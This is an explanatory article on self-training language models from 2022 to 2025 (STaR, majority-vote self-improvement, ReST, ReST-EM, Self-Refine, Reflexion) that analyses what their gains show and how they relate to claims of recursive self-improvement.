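# Self-training and self-rewarding language models: the claims of self-improving AI, 2022 to 2025

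## What these papers meant by a model improving itself

Self-training means fine-tuning a language model on text that the model or its previous version wrote. The idea is older than language models. Machine-learning researchers had long trained classifiers on the classifiers' own confident guesses about unlabelled data, a method called pseudo-labelling. Between 2022 and 2025, a series of papers applied self-training to models that write out reasoning, grade answers and solve problems in mathematics and code. Test scores rose, in some cases without any new human-written answers, and many readers took the results as AI improving itself.

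Self-improvement was appealing partly because expert-written training examples are expensive and hard to collect in bulk. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of the field by Yang, Xerri and colleagues, makes this point and adds that human feedback may become less informative as a model approaches the level of the people giving it. A model that produced its own training material would get around both problems, provided the material was good enough to learn from.

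### How a model learns and answers

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Most of what the model learns about language, facts and mathematics comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Here, "base model" means the model before the self-training under discussion begins, even if it has already had some fine-tuning.

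To produce an answer, software draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. If the network gives token i a score z_i, sampling at temperature T picks that token with probability proportional to exp(z_i / T). If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scored token is about 7 times as likely as the other at T = 1, about 55 times at T = 0.5 and less than 3 times at T = 2. Self-training depends on this variety because it can't select better answers from a sample of 64 if they are all identical.

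A rationale, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Models usually do better on multi-step problems when they write one, because each new token depends on the text before it, so later steps can use intermediate results. A model can still reach the right answer by bad reasoning, for example when two errors cancel.

Majority vote, or self-consistency, samples many rationales for one question and takes the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning. This helps when correct rationales lead to the same answer and mistakes are spread across many different ones. For example, if 40% of samples end in the correct answer and no single wrong answer gets more than 10%, a vote over a few dozen samples will almost always be right, even though any one sample is more likely to be wrong. But if 30% of samples are correct and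 45% share the same mistake, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of example answers. The model generates an answer, some procedure gives it a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This still requires a way to score each attempt, but nobody has to write good answers in advance. A simpler, related method keeps the answers that pass a check, discards the others and fine-tunes the model on what remains.

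### The loop, and where its judgment comes from

Nearly all the self-training papers of these years build on the same loop, of which STaR, from 2022, is the first example:

1. Generate: sample one or more answers to each of many questions.
2. Judge: decide which answers are good.
3. Train: fine-tune on the good answers, or reward them.
4. Repeat with the updated model.

The steps match three stages in the scheme of Yang and colleagues: data acquisition, data selection and model optimization. In their scheme, acquisition can also mean filtering existing web text, or acting in an environment and recording the results. They also add two parts that the loop lacks, a stage that refines answers without changing the weights and a layer that automatically evaluates the whole process.

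Generating and training are fairly routine engineering. The methods differ in the judge, so the question to ask of any result is where the judge's verdicts come from. For example, a model might sample eight answers to a word problem whose correct answer is 8, with five ending in 8, two in 6 and one in 24.

Suppose a model writes several rationales for a problem, and five of them end in 8. If the researchers already know that the answer is 8, a few lines of code can keep those five. People supplied the answer, so the model contributed only the reasoning. The code also keeps any faulty rationale that happens to end in 8.

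Selecting the samples that end in the model's most frequent answer, 8, keeps the same five rationales without an answer key. If five of the eight samples had ended in 6, the loop would have trained the model on the rationales ending in 6.

To use the model's own scores, researchers prompt it to rate each of the eight answers, perhaps on a five-point scale, and train it towards the ones it rated highest. This also works for essays and advice, where there is no answer key and no two answers match closely enough to count as votes for the same answer. But the training will also reinforce whatever the model systematically overrates.

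A computer can check code the model wrote by running it against test cases, so the result does not depend on the model's evaluation of its own work. A person or a model still has to write the tests, and the check is only as good as those tests.

Known answers and independently written program tests are external verifiers because the verdict comes from outside the model being trained. The usual definition of self-improvement does not settle whether a method that relies on them should count. Yang and colleagues require autonomy, meaning that the process runs without ongoing human annotation or correction, and continuity, meaning that each round builds on the one before. They explicitly allow teacher models, verifiers and reward models. By that definition, a model is improving itself even if it is trained for several rounds against an answer key that people wrote, or on the verdicts of a stronger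 model.

"Self-improvement" is a defensible term here, but it covers quite different achievements. Checking a model's answers against an answer key adds information that people already had to each round of training. Votes and self-assigned scores add no new information about the right answers, so any gain has to come from something the base model could already do at least some of the time.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

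"Some of the time" has a standard measure. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its pass@64 on that problem is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, pass@64 is only about 6%, and it needs roughly 700 samples for a 50% chance of at least one success.

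For a whole test, researchers compute pass@k for each problem and then average the results. The order matters because models with the same average accuracy can have different pass@k scores. A model that solves one problem in twenty every time and never solves the rest has an average accuracy of 5%, the same as a model that solves every problem 5% of the time. The first model's pass@64 is 5%, while the second's is 96%.

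Whether a model can learn from its correct answers also depends on the judge. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about three of 64 answers will be correct. An answer key can pick these out for training, but a majority vote will usually discard them because some wrong answer is likely to appear more than three times. If training then raises pass@1 from 5% to 60%, the model becomes far more useful on that problem, even though the base model could already solve it in 64 tries.

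### Three meanings of self-improvement

People used the phrase loosely before most of these papers appeared. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023), a list kept for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, contained 39 cases by October 2023. They include models that write prompts for other models, a model that revises its own drafts, automated machine-learning experiments, and models that generate training data for their successors. Only some of these change any model's weights. At least three activities are called self-improvement, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

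Most of the papers from 2022 to 2025 are about training a model on its own output, which changes the model's weights. People choose the questions, write the training code, design the judge and decide when to stop.

Some systems improve the program around a model without changing the model's weights. This program, often called scaffolding, controls what the model is asked, which tools run and what happens to the replies. The Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023 starts with a short program that uses a language model to improve other code, then applies that program to its own source. In the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a coding agent edits its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of earlier versions as starting points for further edits. In both cases, the program gets better at using the model. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction between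 model self-improvement, which targets a model's internal capabilities, and "self-evolving agents", which adapt through tools, memory and feedback.

AI doing the research that builds its successor is the oldest of the three ideas and by far the largest claim. It goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information reproduces the central passage in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

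Good's argument starts from a machine that already exceeds people at everything, and it doesn't explain how a weaker system would get there. Self-training papers start with much weaker models in a loop that people designed, so a rising test score in one of them neither confirms nor refutes his argument. His conclusion also assumes that design skill is the main constraint on progress. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, disputes this in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), arguing that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. He also notes that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades.

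Good's idea is now called recursive self-improvement, but AI labs disagree on what the term covers. Some apply it to any feedback from AI into model development, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process, according to an Associated Press report in CityNews, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic defines it as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and says that AI has not yet reached that point.

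AI systems were doing a large and fast-growing part of this research by autumn 2026, under human direction, according to the laboratories' own figures. Anthropic rated its model Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic found no measured area where Claude worked fully autonomously. OpenAI estimated in its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

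There are reasons to be cautious about both sets of numbers. Claude studied how Anthropic's staff carried out the sampled tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that part of its rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The same article also reports where ideas came from, which bears more directly on Good's argument. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 model. For its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

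The one outside check comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It is harder to say how much of that speed-up comes from AI, and outsiders cannot easily check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in response that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to state exactly how much, and that in METR's view AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

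## Models trained on their own reasoning, 2022

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, March 2022), from Stanford University and Google Research, described a loop for training a language model on rationales it had written itself. The name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Researchers already knew that rationales helped, but having people write thousands of them for fine-tuning was expensive. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, known as few-shot prompting, took less work but usually left the model less accurate than one fine-tuned on answers alone. Large datasets of questions and answers without reasoning already existed, and STaR uses the model to fill in the missing reasoning.

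### How STaR works

One round goes as follows:

1. Put about ten worked examples in front of each question, and have the model write a rationale and an answer.
2. Compare the answer with the known one, and keep the rationale only if they match.
3. For each question the model got wrong, ask again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. If the new rationale ends in that answer, keep it and delete the hint.
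4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then start again with the fine-tuned model writing the rationales.

Zelikman and colleagues used the term "rationalization" for the second attempt, in which the model is given the correct answer as a hint. One of their examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model reasons that the answer should be a place where groceries go before the checkout. The hint is removed before training, so the model learns from the example as if it had found the answer unaided.

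The filter also has an interpretation in reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If x is a question, y its known answer, and r̂ and ŷ the rationale and answer that the model samples, the direction of training that raises the total expected reward J is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) ]

The sum runs over all the questions, and 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Only samples with correct answers therefore contribute, and each raises the probability of its own rationale. Fine-tuning on the filtered rationales approximates this, using one output per question and taking many training steps on the same batch.

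A question that the model always gets wrong therefore contributes nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues noted that improvement ends when the model fails to solve new problems in the training set. They added rationalization, in which the model sees the correct answer and can work backwards to the reasoning. This lets it train on hard problems it could not solve unaided.

In each round, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model instead of continuing from the previous round's version, so only a set of written rationales passed from one round to the next. They did this to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

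### What STaR gained

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a publicly available model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% with few-shot rationales and 72.5% after STaR. That gain overstates the effect of training on self-written rationales, because STaR also used the correct answers to 9,741 training questions. GPT-J fine-tuned to output those same answers without any reasoning scored 60.0%. The 12.5-point difference between this score and STaR's is a fairer measure of what the rationales added.

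A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger than the model trained with STaR, scored 73.0%. The half-point gap between them is about six questions on a development set of 1,221, so the two models performed about equally well. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until accuracy stopped rising and reported the best result, which probably overstates STaR's accuracy a little.

The clearest demonstration was in arithmetic, where the task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each column and carry. At first, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples. One round with rationalization raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the working. Without rationalization, the model generally did badly at sums of one length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter.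 In another experiment, the researchers introduced longer sums partway through training, and the model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had never trained on sums of those lengths.

GSM8K was much harder for GPT-J. This set of grade-school word problems, which take two to eight steps, became the standard test for the papers that followed. GPT-J scored 3.1% with few-shot rationales and 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR nearly doubled that to 10.7%, after 36 rounds without rationalization and another 10 with it. By the end, only 28.7% of the training problems had yielded a rationale to learn from, and hints accounted for 0.5%, or about 37 of the 7,473 problems.

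Faulty rationales pass the filter most easily on multiple-choice questions, where guessing among five options succeeds 20% of the time. The filter would be weaker still on yes-or-no questions, because half of all guesses would pass. Some rationales that reached correct CommonsenseQA answers were circular, in that they only restated what the question required and asserted that the chosen option met the requirement. Still, the reasoning seems to have improved somewhat. Twenty crowdworkers compared rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to rank the STaR version higher.

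The model must also be able to get some answers right by more than luck before the first round. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving this way even on arithmetic.

Zelikman and colleagues described STaR as, to their knowledge, the first technique that lets a pretrained large language model iteratively use its own language modelling to improve itself. The claim needed careful wording because similar methods already existed. They took the loop from Expert Iteration, a 2017 reinforcement-learning method in which a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate a slower "expert" and then takes its place. Another group had already used a similar loop to train a language model on formal proofs, with a proof checker judging each attempt. STaR added a version for reasoning in ordinary language that needed only an answer key.

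### Replacing the answer key with a vote

Near the end of the paper, Zelikman and colleagues suggested that STaR might work without an answer key if one sampled many rationales at high temperature and treated the majority answer as correct. But when they tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 as a substitute for rationalization, GPT-J more often reached right answers by wrong reasoning, and training on that reasoning made the model worse. On arithmetic, its written working became nonsense.

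Seven months later, Jiaxin Huang, Shixiang Shane Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) that training on majority votes did work, at least with a far larger model. They used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, 90 times as many as GPT-J. For each training question, they sampled 32 rationales at a temperature of 0.7, found the most frequent final answer, and kept every rationale that ended in it, without consulting the correct answers.

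One example is a restaurant bill with a $10 appetizer, four $20 main courses and a 20% tip. Two of the three sampled rationales apply the tip to all the food and get $108. The third leaves out the appetizer and gets $96. The majority answer is $108, so the method keeps the first two rationales.

Huang and colleagues found that on the GSM8K training questions, an answer was more likely to be correct when a larger share of samples agreed on it, though the majority could still be wrong. They kept every rationale that led to the majority answer, so questions with more doubtful answers made up less of the training data. For example, a question contributed 30 rationales if 30 of its 32 samples agreed, but only 9 if 9 agreed.

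Each surviving rationale then became four training examples, to stop the model overfitting to one style of prompt. The prompt came with or without worked examples, and the target output was either the full rationale or the bare answer. With 32 samples per question, each question could yield up to 128 training examples. Training on all four formats raised PaLM's GSM8K accuracy with a single rationale from 56.5% to 73.5%, while training only on bare answers raised it to 61.6%. The peer-reviewed version of *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) added a run that used only rationales with worked examples in the prompt, which reached 69.4%.

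They tested the model on GSM8K and five other benchmarks: DROP (reading passages that require arithmetic), ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions), and two parts of ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | One rationale, before | One rationale, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
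|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

On GSM8K, the trained model scored 73.5% with one rationale, almost exactly what the base model scored by voting over 32. Much of the gain therefore came from the model learning to do in one attempt what had previously taken a vote. Training also improved the results of voting. The trained model scored 82.1% when it voted, and it needed only five samples to beat the base model's score with 32.

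Four of the voting scores were records at the time. On GSM8K, the method scored just below the 82.3% achieved by an earlier system that combined 100 outputs with a trained verifier.

The researchers also trained one model on questions from all six benchmarks and tested it on other benchmarks. Every score rose, which they took as evidence that reasoning had improved in general, but the sizes of the gains suggest a narrower improvement. The largest gains, of 8 to 10 points, came on MNLI and another part of ANLI, which closely resemble the ANLI questions in the training mixture. On the three benchmarks that the paper calls significantly different from the training tasks, accuracy rose by 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0 points.

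### How much the model supplied by itself

Training "without labels" still relied on people to write the training questions and the worked examples in the prompts. The training questions also came from the same benchmarks as the test questions. Jiaxin Huang and colleagues tried removing each of the two human contributions, the questions and the examples.

To replace the training questions, the researchers showed PaLM samples from a pool of ten real GSM8K problems, had it write new ones, and kept those on which its answers agreed strongly. Training on this set raised single-rationale accuracy from 56.5% to 66.2% and voting accuracy from 74.4% to 78.1%. This was about half the improvement from the real training questions, which had given 73.5% and 82.1%. Replacing the human-written worked examples with ones PaLM generated barely changed accuracy. Without fine-tuning, voting over 40 samples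 reached 74.2% with PaLM's examples and 74.4% with the human-written ones.

The gains depended heavily on model size. On UL2, a public model with 20 billion parameters, the same procedure raised GSM8K accuracy from 5.4% to 6.1% with one rationale and from 6.4% to 7.9% with voting, and two of its scores on other benchmarks fell slightly. Huang and colleagues attributed this to larger models having more implicit reasoning ability for the method to draw on. It probably also matters that voting fills the training set with mistakes when a model's majority answer is right only about 6% of the time.

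Smaller models gained a lot from training on PaLM's rationales. An 8-billion-parameter version went from 5.0% to 33.4% on GSM8K, and a 62-billion-parameter version went from 29.7% to 57.4%, slightly above the original 540-billion-parameter model. This is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, rather than self-improvement.

After training, the best temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2. Jiaxin Huang and colleagues believed this was due to lower entropy, meaning that the trained model's probabilities were concentrated on fewer outputs. A higher temperature restores some of the variety that voting requires. They reported no measurement of entropy, but the explanation is plausible because they had trained the model on outputs that already agreed with each other. Using 1.2 also gave the trained model a small advantage in the comparison, because the researchers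 chose it from four settings using the GSM8K and DROP evaluation questions, while the base model's 0.7 came from earlier work.

The October paper reports one round of training and does not test whether a second round of voting and training would have helped further. STaR had run for dozens of rounds, but it used an answer key.

### The reception in 2022

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the paper in his newsletter at the end of October under the headline "Recursively self-improving LMs (!!!)" (*Import AI 308*, 2022). He called its results "mindblowing" and its method "self-bootstrapping", but his explanation was more modest. He saw the paper as a case of capabilities overhang, meaning that existing models can do more than they appear to, and researchers mostly need to find ways to bring out those abilities.

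Recursive improvement would add ability with each pass. The experiment fits the idea of an overhang of existing ability much better, since every answer in the training data came from the base model. Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues later built a theory of self-improvement starting from the same limit in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025).

News coverage was mostly accurate about the method. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that language models "can improve themselves", but also that the most consistent answers are not necessarily correct. In *Google Publishes Technique for AI Language Model Self-Improvement*, written for the software site InfoQ, Alford (2023) described the method as fine-tuning a model on a dataset the model itself had generated. He also quoted the researchers' plan to combine such data with existing human-labelled data.

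The distillation result caused more confusion. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, on the Gladstone AI podcast, Harris (2022) called the method a "significant breakthrough" and said that a small model fine-tuned with it could beat models nine times larger. That small model had learned from rationales written by the 540-billion-parameter model. Anyone repeating the result would have needed the large model first, so the result did little to support his conclusion that misuse had become cheaper.

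Both 2022 papers also appeared on lists of AI systems contributing to AI progress. Thomas Woodside started one in July with *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* (2022), arguing that recursive self-improvement was "not in the future, it's in the present". He acknowledged in the same post that his examples relied on people to make them work, and were not the often-imagined case of a single system improving itself without help. The eleven entries in his follow-up, *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress* (2022), included STaR and the majority-vote paper alongside chip design, compiler optimization and code completion for Google's engineers. Most of the entries did not involve a model learning from its own output.

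The closest reading of the paper came from the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss AI safety. The discussion, *Paper: Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), began while the paper was still anonymous. One commenter thought "self-improvement" was a reasonable name, but "only vaguely related" to the kind AI safety researchers had discussed in the 2010s, in which an AI redesigns its own architecture. The commenter also found it bizarre that the method worked at all. Another suggested that the base model represented the world inconsistently, and that training it on its own most common answers made it more consistent and therefore more accurate.

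A third commenter complained that the paper had renamed semi-supervised learning, the decades-old family of methods that includes pseudo-labelling. Someone replied that those methods start from a small set of correct labels, while the paper's method used none. The reply is right about the labels, but the complaint is partly justified. Huang and colleagues acknowledged the connection in their paper and claimed only the use of rationales and voting as new.

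One worry in the thread was that the method might entrench bad habits, like a child practising whatever maths felt right with nobody to check it. Later experience partly supports this. The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) finds that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't.

Another commenter found no mention of recursion or repeated rounds, and argued that even the smaller gain from self-written questions would matter if the process could be repeated many times. The commenter also asked whether the published figures came from a single round, which they did, or were the most that any number of rounds could give.

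## Repeated rounds and self-correction, 2023

Two Google DeepMind papers from 2023 tested repeated rounds of self-training. In both, the score used for training kept rising with further rounds, but human ratings in one paper and accuracy on new problems in the other soon levelled off or fell.

### ReST and its learned judge

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, worked on machine translation. A sentence has many good translations, so an answer key can't do the judging. They used Metric X, a separate model that scores translations and serves as a stand-in for human preferences. The method has two steps:

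1. Grow: the current model translates each source sentence many times, and the samples join the original human translations in one pool.
2. Improve: Metric X scores the pool, and the model trains on everything above a threshold. This step repeats on the same pool with a higher threshold each time, for example 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sampling is the expensive part, so several Improve steps share one Grow step. Each higher threshold leaves a smaller but better set of translations.

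On a German-to-English benchmark, a model trained only on human translations had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Adding its own unfiltered samples to the training data raised that to 71.9. Four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from filtering the samples. On an internal dataset of web text, the second Grow step added only 0.8 points.

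People then rated the translations from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST scored higher than the original model, but the human ranking of the versions did not match the ranking by reward. Human ratings were highest after one Grow step, even though a second raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues suspected that Metric X became less reliable as the model's translations grew less like those the metric was trained to score. They suggested retraining the metric on fresh human ratings between Grow steps.

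### Beyond Human Data

In December 2023, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues replaced the learned judge with a reward of 1 or 0 in *Beyond Human Data*. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a solution earned 1 if its final answer matched the known one. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a program earned 1 if it passed the test cases. They called the method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, an old statistical technique that alternates between two steps.

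The expectation step works out what the model's output would look like if it kept only its successes. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x, and r(x, y) is the reward, the target is

q(y | x) = r(x, y) · p(y | x) / Σ r(x, y′) · p(y′ | x)

where the sum runs over all possible solutions y′. Suppose a model has three correct ways of solving a problem, which it writes 10%, 6% and 4% of the time, and it is wrong the other 80%. The target drops the wrong solutions and scales up the rest to 50%, 30% and 20%. The maximization step then trains the model to match this target. In practice, this is STaR's loop with many sampled solutions per problem instead of one.

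If both steps are exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of success never falls from one round to the next, but this guarantee applies only to the training problems. A solution that the model never writes also has zero probability in the target distribution.

ReST-EM samples from a fixed model for a whole round, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the model generating the samples changes throughout training. Keeping the model fixed makes ReST-EM easier to run on very large models. Singh and colleagues pointed out that the 2022 majority-vote method was in effect one round of the same algorithm, with a vote in place of the answer key.

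"Beyond Human Data" tested several sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on 7,500 MATH training problems and 2,342 introductory APPS problems. In each round, the model generated 32 solutions per MATH problem or 64 per APPS problem. The method kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. As in STaR, each round fine-tuned the original model rather than the one from the previous round. The method left out STaR's hints because they had produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning.

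The largest model, PaLM 2-L, gained 6.34 points on MATH, mostly in the first round. It scored 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third, which would put its starting score near 35.6%. On APPS it gained 6.4 points, nearly all in the first round. Further rounds lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate set of short programming problems.

To test whether a single round with more data would do as well, Singh and colleagues drew three times as many MATH solutions from PaLM 2-L and trained on them once. The result was 40.3%, slightly below the second and third rounds, so repetition seems to have helped a little, but the differences are small. In another experiment, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000. They attributed this to chance variation between training runs, but repeating the runs to measure that variation would have been too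 expensive.

Accuracy on the training problems rose about linearly with every round. Singh and colleagues attributed the widening gap between training and test accuracy to overfitting. This would also explain why results got worse sooner on APPS, which had less than a third as many training problems.

The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L also had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested, usually by the widest margin at k = 1. With a majority vote over 64 samples, training raised accuracy on MATH from 44.02% to 48.82%. The base model with a vote (44.02%) still beat the fine-tuned model answering once (41.9%), so three rounds of training had captured only part of what was already in the base model's samples. The largest gains came on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

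The paper's title comes from a comparison with human-written solutions. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH problems for which PaLM 2-L had found at least one correct solution. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on a human solution to each problem and another copy on a solution the model had written. The second copy did better, perhaps because the model's solutions were closer to the way it already wrote. The method replaced only the human-written solutions and still depended on existing problem sets with answers and tests. Singh and colleagues listed the need for problems and a reward function as its main limitations.

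Later versions changed how the filtered solutions are used. In *ReST-RL* (2025), developed mainly for code, the model writes new endings for partial solutions that pass the filter and is rewarded for the good ones instead of being trained to copy them. *ReST-RL* reported better results than several standard reinforcement-learning methods on coding benchmarks.

### Revising an answer without training

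Two papers from March 2023 tested ways to improve a model's answers without changing its weights. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and rewrites the answer using the feedback, up to four times. For example, a model asked for code to add the numbers from 1 to N wrote a loop. Its feedback was that the loop was slow and the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be better, and its second draft used the formula.

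Madaan and colleagues tested this on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 points. The share of programs GPT-4 optimized rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and its coverage rose from 15% to 45% when writing text that had to include 20 to 30 given concepts. Some of the other gains look larger than they are. On dialogue, GPT-4's score went from 25.4% to 74.6%, but these are the two sides of a single head-to-head comparison. Judges preferred the revised reply about three times in four, a clear win but only 24.6 points above an even split.

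On grade-school mathematics, the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. The problem was the feedback, since ChatGPT found nothing wrong with its own solution in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was built for agents that try a task several times. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and that text goes into the prompt for the next try. The signal that an attempt had failed came from a different place in each experiment:

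- In AlfWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, a simple rule flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. Some runs used a language model as the judge instead. With the rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, and the overall gain was 22 points.
- In HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the program compared each answer with the known one. GPT-4 rose from 39% to 51% on 100 questions when it searched for the facts itself, and from 68% to 80% when the prompt supplied the right passages.
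- In programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and ran its code against them. Accuracy on HumanEval rose from 80.1% to 91.0%.

The reflections mattered on HotpotQA, where retrying the failed questions without them solved none. The programming results also depended on the quality of the model's own tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%, and 16.3% of the programs that passed all of these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

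Shinn and colleagues also tried the method without tests on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. Reflection without tests solved 52%, because the model could not detect when a program was already correct and kept editing it.

### Taking away the answer key

In October 2023, Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues asked in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* how much of the reported improvement from self-correction would remain without outside help. Several earlier experiments, including Reflexion on HotpotQA, had used the known answers, called oracle labels, to decide when to stop revising, so the models retried only wrong answers.

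Under that rule, the score cannot fall. With two revisions, a question counts as solved if any of three attempts is right, so the score closely resembles pass@3. Jie Huang and colleagues first reproduced the gains with oracle labels, then had the models determine, without those labels, whether to keep an answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised with oracle labels | Revised once, no labels | Revised twice, no labels |
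|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

The largest oracle gain, on CommonsenseQA, is the least impressive, because random guessing would achieve most of it. Each question has five options, so after a wrong answer, guessing at random among the other four and ruling out each guess marked wrong would fix half of the errors within two tries. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

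Without labels, no score in the table improved. Some of the drops amount to only a few questions, because all the models except GPT-3.5 answered just 200 questions per benchmark, or 100 for HotpotQA. GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 91.5% is eight questions. Llama-2, an open model, fell much further on GSM8K, from 62% to 36.5% after two revisions. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. GPT-4-Turbo lost only one question in 200 on GSM8K under the mildest of three prompts, but none of the three raised its score.

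A little algebra shows why revision is hard for a model that is already good. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a) · f − a · b

A model with 95.5% accuracy gives about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so if it changes 1% of its right answers to wrong ones, it must correct more than 21% of its wrong answers to improve its accuracy. Jie Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. The researchers attributed this to the models' inability to judge their own reasoning properly.

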